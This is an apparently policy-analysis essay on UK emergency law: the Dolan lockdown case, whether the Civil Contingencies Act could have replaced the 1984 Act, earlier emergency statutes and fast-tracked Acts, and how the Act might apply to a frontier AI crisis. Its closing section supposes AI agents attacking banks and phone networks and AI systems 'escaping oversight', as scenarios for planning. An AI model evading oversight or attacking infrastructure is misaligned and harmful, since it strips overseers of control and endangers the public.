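The Court of Appeal decided *Dolan v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* on 1 December 2020. Ministers had long since replaced the first lockdown regulations, so a ruling on them could no longer change what people were allowed to do. But ministers were still using the same power, and England's second national lockdown had one more day to run. The judges therefore allowed the claim to proceed on the first ground, but rejected that ground. They refused permission on the others.

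According to the Lords committee's summary of both courts' reasoning, the claimants mainly argued that the Act did not plainly authorise anything as sweeping as a national stay-at-home order. The judges replied that the Act was meant for general measures of exactly that sort and for this kind of pandemic. They also thought that decisions about urgency and proportionality were for the minister. Later that month, the Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal.

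The result also depends on a stay-at-home order not counting as isolation or quarantine. This is a sensible reading of the regulations. People under lockdown could go out with any reasonable excuse, including to shop, to exercise and often to work, whereas a person in quarantine must normally stay away from everyone else. A stricter order that allowed nobody out would have been harder to defend.

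Dolan and his fellow claimants also sued the Education Secretary over the closure of schools, but there was no order for a court to quash. The government had announced the closures and asked schools and parents to cooperate, rather than using its power under the Coronavirus Act. The only accompanying legal change was that parents no longer committed an offence by keeping children at home. Alison Young, a professor of public law at Cambridge, told the Lords committee that governing by advice in this way made decisions harder to challenge in court.

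Claimants faced another difficulty because ministers were amending the rules every few weeks. A claimant who stuck to the original case risked winning a ruling about a law that no longer existed. Yet Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal urges consideration of rule changes to procedure* reports that the judges criticised a trend towards "rolling" judicial review, in which claimants keep altering their case as events develop, and complained about long and complicated grounds of challenge. The criticism of rolling review is understandable, because courts need a fixed decision to examine.

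### What the ruling left unresolved

The Lords committee accepted in 2021 that the legality of using the 1984 Act was "no longer in doubt". Much of the academic criticism still applies after *Dolan*, because it concerns whether ministers should have used the Act this way, not whether they could. Moosavian and colleagues, writing after the judgment, objected that the government had relied heavily on public health regulations "with minimal scrutiny". Sumption had argued in an October 2020 lecture that ministers should have put a lockdown power designed for COVID-19 into the Coronavirus Act. The Lords committee agreed that this would have improved Parliament's oversight and might have made the law clearer.

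The Institute for Government doubted that debating such a power would have taken more time than the government had, because MPs managed to improve the bill in the time available. For example, after the Labour MP Naz Shah raised concerns about religious burials, with the support of 100 MPs, the government accepted an amendment requiring councils to consider a dead person's beliefs. A clause on lockdown would have been far more contentious, but few MPs opposed lockdown that week, and a short clause with an expiry date would probably have passed.

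Without such a clause, ministers relied for more than eight months on a disputed reading of the 1984 Act. If the Court of Appeal had rejected that reading, the penalties people had paid under the first lockdown would have had no legal basis, and neither would the lockdown then in force. Officials had advised against the CCA in February partly to avoid this kind of risk, but ministers took it under the 1984 Act, and the court accepted their reading.

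*Dolan* suggests that judges will interpret an emergency power broadly when the danger is the one Parliament had in mind, and will be reluctant to overrule a minister on urgency. Officials' fear of losing a case under the CCA therefore looks somewhat exaggerated, although the CCA's tests are stricter. The case is much less reassuring for a minister who wants to use a law that Parliament passed for a different purpose. The government won because Parliament had rewritten the 1984 Act after one dangerous epidemic to prepare for another. Without that history, the general words of section 45C might not have justified confining the population of England.

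## Would the Civil Contingencies Act have worked better?

If ministers had imposed the first lockdown under the CCA, MPs would have voted on it by 1 April 2020 instead of 4 May. The lockdown would probably not have started any sooner, because ministers can make regulations within hours under either law and did not decide to order people in England to stay at home until 23 March. The choice of law mainly affected how soon and how often Parliament voted, and whether it could change the rules.

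### The first lockdown under CCA rules

The first lockdown regulations for England were in force for 100 days, from 26 March to 4 July. If Hancock had made the same rules on the same day under the CCA, for England only, they would have lapsed at the end of 24 April. Regulations under the CCA last at most 30 days, which run from the date ministers make them, as the Cabinet Office confirmed in 2026. The Act's time limits count every calendar day, including the first, and do not pause for a recess as the 28 days in the 1984 Act do. Three sets of regulations can last no more than 90 days, so the government would have needed at least four.

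The Commons had risen for Easter on 25 March and was not due back until 21 April. The CCA would have required the Speaker to recall MPs by Monday 30 March, and the Lords would have had to return too. If Hancock had laid the regulations on the day he made them, both Houses would have had until Wednesday 1 April to approve them.

The table shows one timetable that would have covered all 100 days. In it, ministers make the third set of regulations early, because the Commons was away again from 20 May to 2 June and a later date could have forced a second recall.

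| Regulations | Ministers make and lay them | Both Houses must approve by | They lapse at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 26 March | 1 April, after a recall | 24 April |
| Second set | 22 April | 28 April | 21 May |
| Third set | 18 May | 24 May (in practice 20 May, before the recess) | 16 June |
| Fourth set | 15 June | 21 June | 14 July |

Ministers also amended the actual regulations four times. Under the CCA, amendments are also emergency regulations, so they need approval within seven days. The first amendment took effect on 22 April, and ministers could have included it in the second set. The other three would have needed separate votes, for a total of seven approvals in each House. The Commons never debated the fourth amendment. In reality, it debated the first lockdown regulations and their amendments on three days, and its approval on 4 May was enough to keep the main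 rules in force until ministers replaced them in early July.

The recall would have been awkward because MPs would have had to travel to London in the first week of lockdown. Hallett also lists Hancock among the senior figures who were ill with COVID-19 around that time. But another minister could have stood in for him, and the parties could have agreed on a small attendance. An unopposed motion does not need a formal vote, and the Commons had just passed the whole Coronavirus Bill without one.

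Ministers could have avoided the recall by making the regulations on 24 March, the day after Johnson's broadcast, and getting both Houses to approve them before they rose on 25 March. The regulations would then have lasted until the end of 22 April, when Parliament was back. This assumes that officials had a text ready, and if they did, ministers could have used the 1984 Act just as quickly. But ministers would have had a stronger reason to hurry under the CCA, because missing the 25 March deadline would have meant recalling Parliament.

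The later renewals are a bigger problem for the CCA than the recall. Ministers would have had to be satisfied each time that the need for a new set of regulations was urgent. That would have been easy in March and probably in April. By 15 June the government would have had almost three months to take a lockdown bill through Parliament, and a claimant could have asked why it had not done so. Ministers could have answered that the regulations were still urgently needed, but that argument would have weakened with every renewal. The CCA therefore looks better suited to the first month or two of a lockdown than to all 100 days.

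### The stop-gap proposal

In September 2020 the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee proposed this kind of short use. It accepted that a purpose-made Act has advantages, but saw a "potential role" for the CCA as a "stop-gap" that would have let MPs examine the Coronavirus Bill in more detail. It wanted the government to consider the same approach in future emergencies. It also recommended that any emergency Act Parliament passes very quickly should have safeguards equivalent to the CCA's, including regular renewal.

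The committee did not set out a timetable, but the one above shows roughly what was possible. The first two sets of regulations would have lasted until 21 May. Parliament returned on 21 April, so it would have had about four weeks for the bill instead of three sitting days. Four weeks is still short for a bill of several hundred pages, but a select committee could have taken evidence on it, and members could have gone through the clauses roughly in order of importance. They could also have added a lockdown power with its own expiry date.

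Edward Argar, the health minister, had rejected the idea when the committee put it to him in July. He doubted whether the CCA's powers went far enough, and his main other objection was that nobody knew "when and if Parliament would be able to return". He said the government preferred to give Parliament a debate, however short, while it was still sitting, rather than rely on imperfect powers for a long time until it could return.

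The worry was genuine, but it does not fit how the CCA works. Emergency regulations would have lapsed a week after ministers laid them unless Parliament approved them. A determined government could have made new ones after each lapse, but it would have been openly governing without Parliament's approval. The main danger was that the powers would run out, and having a draft bill ready for Parliament to pass in a single day's sitting would have given some protection against that.

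Argar's objection applies better to the lockdown regulations that Hancock made under the 1984 Act. If Parliament had been unable to return on 21 April, the restrictions could have continued for months without a vote because the deadline would have stayed paused.

A stop-gap would have had drawbacks that the committee did not discuss. Officials who were already overstretched would have had to draft regulations as well as a bill. The CCA cannot change criminal hearings, so those changes would have needed a separate short Act before Easter. The later Act would have had to take over from the regulations without a gap, so that a retired nurse who had registered in April did not lose that registration in May. These problems seem manageable, and ministers could have left parts of the bill out of the regulations. They never used the mental health powers in England, for example, so patients and doctors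 would have lost nothing if Parliament had taken until May to examine them.

### Would more votes have meant better scrutiny?

More parliamentary votes would almost certainly not have ended the lockdown or defeated the government. The Commons renewed the Coronavirus Act's powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by another large majority the following March, and without a formal vote in October 2021. It approved the second national lockdown by 516 to 38. Many MPs had grown impatient with restrictions by autumn 2020. Since the Commons still backed the government then, it is very unlikely to have voted down a stay-at-home order in the first week of April that year.

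The third renewal of the Coronavirus Act shows the risk of letting votes become routine. Under the CCA, Parliament would have voted every month, and ministers could have limited each debate to 90 minutes, as they did for the Coronavirus Act's reviews.

But MPs won most of their concessions during the pandemic before a vote, when ministers were counting potential rebels. David Davis got his six-monthly reviews this way, and Sir Graham Brady got Hancock's promise of votes before national measures took effect. In December 2021 roughly 100 Conservative MPs voted against Covid passes, which went through only with Labour's support. A revolt that large tends to make ministers more careful about what they propose next. A deadline every 30 days would have given backbenchers this leverage more often and much earlier.

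MPs would also have had more to bargain over, because Parliament can amend emergency regulations made under the Act. An MP who supported the lockdown but wanted a clearer list of reasons for leaving home could have asked for that change alone.

An early debate could have helped even if MPs had not changed the rules. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee reported that parents of autistic children had threatened a judicial review because their children needed to go out for exercise more than once a day. The once-a-day limit was never law in England, and a minister answering questions on 1 April would have had to say so. Domestic abuse charities worried that the rules did not say clearly enough that people could leave home to escape an abuser, and a plain answer in the Commons would have helped them and the police.

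The quality of a debate also depends on what MPs know. Before the first six-monthly review, the committee asked the government to publish its original reasons for each temporary power, its case for keeping it, and the evidence that it was working. Without such material, MPs in a monthly vote are largely deciding whether they trust ministers. Hallett argues that in a long crisis the full Cabinet should also examine whether a measure is necessary and appropriate, especially when ministers are making law without Parliament's scrutiny.

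The CCA would have been moderately better than the 1984 Act for lockdown. Parliament would have voted almost five weeks earlier and could have corrected the rules, and ministers would not have needed a disputed reading of public health law. The CCA would have been worse than the Coronavirus Act for reforms that had to last a year or more, though it could have allowed time to write a better Act.

### What the reviews recommended

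The Cabinet Office's March 2022 review, the first official review after the pandemic began, found Part 2 "fit for purpose as an option of last resort" and recommended leaving the triple lock unchanged (Cabinet Office, 2022). It covered the pandemic in a couple of sentences, stating that the government had "carefully considered" the CCA but had not needed it in the end.

The review relied partly on a public call for evidence, in which 77 per cent of those who answered the question on the triple lock opposed changing it. This is weak evidence about the choice made in 2020. The 214 responses on the CCA came largely from people who work with Part 1, including 33 of England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, where emergency services, councils and the NHS plan together. Respondents could also oppose changing the triple lock and still think that the pandemic had met its conditions.

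The Cabinet Office preferred laws designed for one sector because Parliament has already examined them and the people who use them know them. This is a good argument in general, but it is weaker for the 1984 Act, since Parliament had not clearly considered a national lockdown when it examined those powers. The review also says the triple lock ensures that emergency legislation goes through Parliament in the normal way wherever possible. But in 2020 ministers avoided the CCA and still imposed lockdown without a prior vote.

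The Cabinet Office wanted only one change to Part 2, which was to abolish the regional coordinators. The government had closed its nine regional offices in 2010, but the Act still requires a coordinator for every English region that emergency regulations cover. A minister using the CCA for a lockdown of England would have had to appoint nine coordinators without regional offices to support them. This would have been inconvenient but not a serious obstacle. *An Independent Review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2022), which the Covid-19 Inquiry later took into evidence, also examined the arrangements that support the Act.

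The *Final Report of the Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) in May 2024, comes closest to a direct answer on pandemics, and that answer is against the CCA. The retired Court of Appeal judge Sir Jack Beatson and 12 other outside experts heard from 82 people and organisations in the UK and ten other jurisdictions. According to BIICL, they rejected both an entirely new public health Act and the idea that the CCA "would generally be a suitable legislative tool" for public health emergencies.

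The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers (2024) preferred to amend the 1984 Act and its Scottish equivalent and keep them as the framework. It also accepted that Parliament might have to pass a new Act during an emergency to deal with unforeseen problems. This is a sensible plan for the next pandemic, because an amended 1984 Act could include better controls without the CCA's monthly expiry. The plan does not rule out using the CCA as a stop-gap, because the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions and Parliament would still need time to examine any new Act.

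Hallett did not decide which route would have been better in 2020, but two of her 19 recommendations are relevant. One of them, Recommendation 15, proposes that legislatures normally approve public health regulations in draft and that urgent regulations have early expiry dates. It applies to all four governments and would also require ministers to report to their legislatures every two months on their use of emergency powers.

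Recommendation 16 is for the UK government to review the CCA, including whether it could serve as an interim framework until Parliament passes a more specific law. That interim role would be similar to the committee's stop-gap. The review should examine when ministers can use the Act in a public health emergency, consider adjusting safeguards such as the triple lock and the time limits, and lead to clear guidance.

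The first recommendation would tighten control over public health regulations, while the second calls for the government to make the CCA "more adaptable to pandemics", which could mean loosening control under that Act. If Parliament had doubled the 30-day limit, for example, two sets of regulations would have covered the first lockdown instead of four, and Parliament would have lost two of the three renewal votes that make the CCA attractive. Clarifying what "urgent" means would be more useful. A provision stating that ministers may use Part 2 even when Parliament has time to pass a bill would have removed the main legal doubt that officials raised in February 2020, without changing the time limits.

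### The government's response

The UK Government (2026) accepted Hallett's recommendation 16 on 25 March 2026. Ministers must already review the regulations on local emergency planning every five years, and the next review is due before Parliament by March 2027. The government promised to extend that review to the whole Act, including the use of Part 2 in pandemics and other "whole-of-system crises", and to consider whether the safeguards need adjusting. It will then review its guidance on emergency powers.

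The government's answer to recommendation 15 was much less definite. It agreed that emergency laws should have appropriate oversight and said that expiry dates and duties to report "can be useful", but it did not adopt the draft affirmative procedure as the standard. It said that different emergencies need different approaches and that the governments of the day should choose the procedure "on a case-by-case basis". That was already the position in 2020, so the government in effect rejected the recommendation.

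The Cabinet Office ran a consultation for the CCA review from 14 July 2026 to early October. It particularly wanted views on the local resilience system, the role of mayors, and whether to bring central government's own planning under the Act. Emergency powers were not among these priorities. The section on Part 2 has only three questions. One is about whether the triple lock is still appropriate, another covers the use of the powers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the last is for other comments of up to 250 words. The consultation paper describes Hallett's idea of an interim framework but has no specific question about it or the 30-day limit. Many respondents are likely to work in local planning, as in 2021, so the answers may be similar to those given then.

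The Cabinet Office promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date, or by the end of December. On 16 November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) called the government complacent and said that resilience legislation needed updating. The committee's leading recommendations, in *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), are mostly about preparation, such as appointing a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience and imposing legal duties on essential businesses.

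The review could be late. Stephen Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, which monitors such reviews. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews across government in November, down from 47 in May. The Cabinet Office produced its last review of the CCA in March 2022, so it may well meet the deadline again. But any change to the Act would then need a bill, and Part 2 is unlikely to change before the second half of 2027.

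## Does Parliament usually pass a new law in a crisis?

In most crises ministers rely on existing laws. When those are not enough, they normally ask Parliament for a new Act, as they did for COVID-19. No government has used general emergency powers in Great Britain since March 1974, though governments used them fairly often in the half-century before that.

### The Emergency Powers Act 1920

Britain entered the First World War without standing emergency powers like those of the other countries fighting. Within days, Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act, which let the government rule by decree, as Keil describes in *A Very British Dictatorship*. By 1920 ministers wanted a peacetime replacement. The Bennett School article notes that a railway strike in 1919 had shown how easily a dispute could cut off the "necessities of life".

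The Emergency Powers Act 1920 allowed the monarch to proclaim a state of emergency if somebody's actions threatened to deprive much of the community of "the essentials of life" by interfering with transport or with supplies of food, water, fuel or light. Ministers could then make regulations. Several of the CCA's controls come from this Act. A proclamation lasted at most a month, Parliament had to return within five days if it was away, and regulations lapsed after seven days unless both Houses approved them. Herbert Asquith, the former Prime Minister, still worried that ministers would have a "free run of nearly fourteen days" if Parliament was not sitting.

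Governments declared 12 emergencies under the Emergency Powers Act 1920, all over industrial disputes, including the General Strike of 1926. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers* lists the seven after 1954, which involved railway workers, seamen, dockers, electricity workers and miners. Edward Heath's government declared five of those seven in less than four years.

The last emergency began on 13 November 1973, during disputes in the coal and electricity industries, and ended on 11 March 1974. It lasted 118 days, longer than England's first lockdown regulations were in force, and ministers had to renew it every month. The Bennett School dates the last use of the Act to 1974, probably because it counts the renewals. Monthly renewal is workable, although Heath's ministers did not have to bring MPs to London during an epidemic.

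The Act's main weakness was its narrow trigger. A 1964 amendment extended the trigger from people's actions to "events", as Statewatch's *The origins of emergency powers acts in the UK* explains, but the events still had to disrupt supplies or transport. An epidemic that killed thousands of people without disrupting either would not have qualified.

Parliament also passed laws for particular sectors, such as the Energy Act 1976. When protesters blockaded fuel depots in September 2000, ministers took powers under that Act instead of proclaiming an emergency. The fuel protests, severe floods that autumn and the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 persuaded the government to replace the old framework. Douglas Alexander, the minister who introduced the new bill in the Commons, also cited terrorism, new technologies, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

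An early draft of the bill covered threats to "political, administrative or economic stability". A committee of both Houses feared that a government could use this wording to protect "its own existence". According to *Brexit*, a Commons Library briefing by Garton Grimwood and Brooke-Holland (2019), ministers removed the wording, arguing that any such threat serious enough to justify emergency powers would also endanger human welfare.

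By the time the CCA became law in November 2004, ministers had gone 30 years without using its predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920. James Callaghan's government considered proclaiming an emergency during the strikes of early 1979 but decided against it. The 1920 Act did not have the CCA's strict conditions, known as the triple lock, so those conditions cannot fully explain why ministers avoid general emergency powers.

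Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, reports two explanations from Clive Walker for governments' reluctance to use the CCA. Politicians dislike admitting that a crisis might be beyond their control, and they are reluctant to submit to the Act's accountability rules. The first explanation fits the longer history better. Heath's last state of emergency came with a three-day working week and ended a week after he left office, which is unlikely to have encouraged his successors to declare another.

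### The CCA since 2004

The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that Part 2 of the CCA had never been used. In its 2022 review, the department said the government had considered using the powers for "some of the most serious of emergencies" in recent years, but it named only the pandemic. The other well-documented occasion when the government considered them was its planning for a no-deal Brexit.

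In January 2019, *Government 'planning for martial law' under emergency no-deal Brexit preparations* (Foster, 2019) relayed a Sunday Times report that officials had rehearsed using the CCA against disorder. Sir Mark Sedwill, the Cabinet Secretary, soon afterwards dismissed talk of martial law. But he told a parliamentary committee that Part 2 of the CCA might be a "bridging solution" if, for example, some regulations had not gone through in time or it was unclear what powers ministers had. He did not expect to need it, and thought ordinary legislation should deal with anything foreseeable.

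COBR took much the same view of the pandemic a year later. Still, Sedwill was willing to keep the CCA in reserve to fill gaps in the response to an event whose date the government had known for almost two years. His position was more flexible than Gove's later claim that the Act was only for unexpected events.

Governments have also prepared for emergencies by drafting bills in advance. In 2011 ministers published draft legislation to let police hold terrorism suspects for 28 days before charge instead of 14. They planned to introduce it only if an emergency required it. The flu bill served a similar purpose, and having it ready made ministers less likely to need the CCA.

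Ministers have taken the same approach to war. On 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, although the 1920 Act was still in force. Mason counts 377 sets of regulations made under the new Act by the end of the war. He notes that many people consider Part 2 of the CCA inadequate for a war with a major power. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a Defence Readiness Bill containing "powers in reserve". The government does not plan to introduce the bill before 2027.

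### Four Acts passed at speed

The four Acts in this table dealt with a failing bank, a court ruling on surveillance, a surge in energy prices and the possible closure of a steelworks.

| Act | Trigger | Introduction to Royal Assent | Main powers | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008** | The collapse of confidence in the bank Northern Rock and the failure to find an acceptable private buyer | At most 3 days, ending on 21 February 2008 | The Treasury could take banks and building societies into public ownership or transfer their business | The transfer powers lasted one year. The Treasury had to provide for deciding compensation. |
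| **Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014** | A ruling by the EU's top court that the EU law behind Britain's data retention rules was invalid | 3 days, 14–17 July 2014 | Ministers could require telecoms companies to keep records of communications for up to 12 months | Expiry at the end of 2016 and an independent review of surveillance law |
| **Energy Prices Act 2022** | The rise in gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine | 13 days, 12–25 October 2022 | Ministers could subsidise energy bills, limit some generators' revenue and direct energy companies | Time limits on several of the powers |
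| **Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025** | The threatened closure of the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe | Same day, 12 April 2025 | Ministers could direct a steel company's use of its plant and take control if it did not comply | No expiry date and no duty to report to Parliament. Compensation was optional. |

The Coronavirus Act, which took six days, was not unusually quick by this standard. It was a far larger piece of legislation, though.

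Parliament passed these Acts in days, but most of the problems had existed for much longer. Northern Rock's customers queued to withdraw their savings in September 2007, five months before the banking bill. The EU court ruled on data retention on 8 April 2014, but the government did not publish a draft bill until 10 July. Liz Truss announced help with energy bills on 8 September 2022, more than a month before her government introduced legislation. The household scheme still started on 1 October, because suppliers had agreed to apply the lower prices before the law required it.

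The banking Act is the best example of a rushed law working as a stop-gap. The Treasury used it again that autumn to deal with Bradford & Bingley and the UK businesses of two Icelandic-owned banks. Parliament then created a permanent system for failing banks in the Banking Act 2009. The one-year limit probably helped, as the new Act received Royal Assent nine days before the limit ran out.

The data retention Act shows the risk of passing a law quickly. Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged it, and in July 2015 the High Court found that its central power was incompatible with EU law. Judges could set aside part of an Act only because EU law then took priority over it, and they lost that ability with Brexit.

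### The steel Act

In March 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, said its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe were losing money and began consulting on their closure. Talks about government support failed, and ministers feared the furnaces would run out of raw materials. A blast furnace that cools without proper preparation can be very hard to restart. Scunthorpe was the country's last site for making new steel from iron ore and directly employed about 2,700 people.

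On Friday 11 April, during the Easter recess, the government asked for Parliament to return the next day. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that Parliament had last been recalled for a Saturday sitting in 1982, over the Falklands. The Commons met at 11 am, and the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, presented the bill (Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025)). The Lords began a general debate on the plans at 12.08 pm, while the Commons was still considering the bill (Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Take Note* (2025)). The Lords later passed the bill without amendment, and it became law that day.

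The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the Secretary of State give a steel company a notice about particular assets in England, such as a furnace. The minister must think that the company has stopped using the assets or might stop, and that keeping them in use is in the public interest. The company and its managers must then follow the minister's directions, which can require the company to sign contracts, appoint directors, make payments or refrain from starting insolvency proceedings.

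If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything with the assets that the company could do to keep them in safe use. That includes entering the site by force, hiring staff, making management decisions and stopping the company from selling the assets. The government can recover its costs from the company or other businesses in the same group. Anyone who disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years, whereas offences under CCA regulations carry at most three months in prison.

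Ministers do not have to show an emergency or an urgent need before using the Act. The Act does not mention British Steel, so ministers could use it on any steel company with assets in England. The Constitution Society objects that the Act contains "disguised legislation", which ministers can use without parliamentary scrutiny. Directions under the Act fit this description, because companies face criminal penalties for disobeying them and neither House votes on them.

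The criticism is only partly convincing. MPs could not sensibly vote on every order for coking coal, and the company could ask a court to review an unlawful direction. The lack of an expiry date is harder to defend. The banking Act gave the Treasury its powers for a year, and ministers could have accepted a similar limit without making it harder to keep the furnaces running that weekend.

The CCA would have been a poor substitute. Its closed list of harms does not include unemployment or the loss of an industry. Ministers could have cited damage to property if the furnaces failed, but they would still have had to argue that this threatened serious damage to human welfare across at least a region. Parliament would also still have had to be recalled, because it was not due back until 22 April, well beyond the CCA's five-day limit.

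The emergency Act lasted until ministers had a more permanent solution. The government introduced the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill on 14 May 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026) reported that the Bill received Royal Assent on 15 July and that the government nationalised British Steel the next day. Ministers would have had to make at least 16 sets of CCA regulations to cover the 15 months between the two Acts.

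Parliament had two months to consider the nationalisation bill, compared with a single day in 2025. The extra time gave members a proper chance to examine the plans. They could debate compensation, limits on financial assistance and the repeal of the 2025 Act, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. But the government still won the votes easily because of its majority. For instance, MPs voted by 251 to 145 against requiring a statement on the liabilities the state might take on.

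### The Lords Constitution Committee's objections

The House of Lords Constitution Committee has criticised fast-track legislation for years, and in 2009 it argued that governments should fast-track bills only in exceptional circumstances (UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009)). Its examples of fast-tracked laws included anti-terrorism laws and the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, so ministers had also used the procedure outside national emergencies.

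The committee also wrote a list of 14 questions for governments to answer when they want to fast-track a bill. Baroness Laing, one of its members, told the Lords that the explanatory notes to the steel bill left two of them unanswered (Parallel Parliament), but the bill was going to pass that day anyway. Ministers may have to explain themselves when they answer the questions, but they can still fast-track the bill. The committee published its own report on the steel Act on 8 May, almost four weeks after the Act became law.

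The committee has criticised other fast-tracked bills more sharply. It called the routine fast-tracking of laws for Northern Ireland "constitutionally unacceptable" and said the government could have introduced one such bill earlier (Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets ‘constitutionally unacceptable’ fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*). In December 2020, both Houses passed the bill for the UK's post-Brexit relationship with the EU in a single day. In its report on that bill, the committee warned that fast-tracking leaves less time for amendments, restricts public input and can lead to poor legislation (UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU Future Relationship Bill*).

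The committee is right that governments often create their own deadlines. For example, ministers took three months to publish a draft of the data retention bill, then gave Parliament only a week to pass it. The criticism is less persuasive for the steel bill because the furnaces were at immediate risk, although Jingye had announced its consultation more than two weeks earlier.

### How much can these cases show?

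These Acts show that Parliament can pass a short, far-reaching law in a day, even during a recess, and that ministers are willing to ask it to. They do not show how often a crisis leads to a new Act, because this section includes only crises that did. Governments used existing laws to deal with the immediate effects of the London bombings of 2005, the floods of 2007 and the riots of 2011. A fair count would need to include many more events like these.

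The four Acts also provide little evidence that ministers prefer new legislation when they could lawfully use the CCA. Northern Rock's shareholders needed a permanent settlement, which regulations lasting 30 days could not easily provide. The data retention ruling and the steel closure would have been hard to fit within the CCA's definition of an emergency. High energy prices might have met the definition if they had threatened supplies, but the subsidies had to continue for months. Of these crises, only COVID-19 both clearly met the definition and has published records showing that ministers considered and rejected the CCA.

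The older history is better evidence of reluctance because it covers 52 years, two statutes and governments of both main parties. But in the cases since 2008, ministers had at least days to prepare, and Parliament could meet. The case for the CCA is strongest when ministers need new powers within hours or Parliament cannot meet, and these Acts don't show what a government would do then.

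## Could the Civil Contingencies Act be used in a frontier AI emergency?

An AI crisis could give ministers hours to act, several weeks, or no clear deadline, and the CCA's tests give different results in each case. Neither Part 2 of the Act nor the pages on emergency powers in the Cabinet Office's 2026 consultation mention AI, and no court has interpreted Part 2. Any answer therefore has to rest on the Act's general wording and on how the government and its critics read it in 2020.

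Official planning is at an early stage. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 quoted Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warning of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In February an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would include this kind of loss of control. Dan Jarvis replied for the Cabinet Office that the government keeps every risk in the register under review (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

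In early March, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, answered a question about preparations across government by pointing to research at the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In October, he told Parliament that the government was still "developing our plans" for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

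Three hypothetical cases show how the Act might apply. In 2020, the government read the Act to mean that a need is not urgent if Parliament can pass a bill in time to meet it. The critics ask only whether the country needs the measure urgently.

| | An attack disables payments and phones within hours | Testers find a dangerous capability six weeks before a model's release | A developer reports that its systems are escaping oversight |
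|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition of an emergency** | Met, if the damage is serious and affects at least a region | Probably met, if the capability could cause deaths or major disruption | Depends on evidence that links the systems to a harm the Act lists |
| **Occurring or about to occur** | Occurring | Arguable | Arguable |
| **Necessity** | Sector laws cover some of the measures | No AI-specific law stands in the way, but the developer might agree to wait | No AI-specific law stands in the way, but the developer might cooperate |
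| **Urgency, 2020 reading** | Met | Not met | Unclear |
| **Urgency, critics' reading** | Met | Met only as the release approaches, or if the model could leak | Probably met, if the systems are becoming harder to stop |

### An attack that takes effect within hours

Suppose an attacker uses AI agents to break into several banks and a mobile network overnight, and by morning people across the north of England cannot pay for food or call an ambulance. In November 2026, *Cyber chief*, a notice from the government's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

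The phone failure is clearly "disruption of a system of communication". The payments failure is a little less clear, because the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* covers disruption of "a supply of money" but doesn't specify whether that includes card payments as well as cash. But section 22 allows regulations to protect or restore "the activities of banks or other financial institutions", so Parliament evidently anticipated banking failures. A court would probably accept that people who cannot access their wages have lost a supply of money.

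Investigators can take weeks to trace a cyber attack, but ministers would not need to know who was responsible before using the Act. The Act has a separate category for war and terrorism, but an attack that threatens serious damage to human welfare counts as an emergency whether it comes from a hostile state, a criminal gang or an AI system acting on its own.

Asked in October 2025 whether the CCA was adequate for cyber attacks, Jarvis (2025), in *Cybercrime*, called the legislation "deliberately broad ranging". That is a fair description of the definition. Necessity is harder, because ministers already have some narrower powers:

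- Under the Communications Act 2003, a Secretary of State can make the regulator, Ofcom, suspend or restrict a telecoms service to protect public safety or national security.
- Under the Banking Act 2009, the Bank of England can give directions to the operators of recognised payment systems.
- Under the Electricity Act 1989, ministers can direct electricity companies in order to mitigate a civil emergency.

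If ministers only wanted to suspend one phone network, they should use the first of these powers. But Parliament did not write any of them to make a data centre cut off a customer whose rented computers are running an attack. The operator might hesitate, since disconnecting the wrong machines would break its contracts with innocent customers. Emergency regulations could order it to act and protect it from lawsuits afterwards. The CCA also lets ministers make regulations when checking whether an existing power covers what they need would risk serious delay. They could often meet that test in an attack on several industries at once.

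Urgency would be easy to show, because this attack does its damage in less time than Parliament took to pass the steel Act in 2025, which required a day's notice and a Saturday sitting. Both readings therefore support using the CCA. Only Gove's and Rees-Mogg's version of the argument, under which the Act excludes anything the government foresaw, could be an obstacle, because officials have been predicting such attacks. But it would be absurd if a general warning from the NCSC stopped ministers from using the Act to respond when such an attack happened.

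Ministers would have to decide with little information. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the Lords were due to consider again on 7 December 2026, would give regulated organisations 24 hours to send a first notice of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A minister might have to sign emergency regulations, and declare them proportionate, before the fuller report arrived. Both Houses would then have to approve the regulations within seven days, possibly while phones and card payments were still failing. Section 22 of the Civil Contingencies Act requires ministers to have regard to the importance of keeping Parliament and the higher courts able to deal with the regulations, so restoring their communications would be an early priority.

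### A warning several weeks before release

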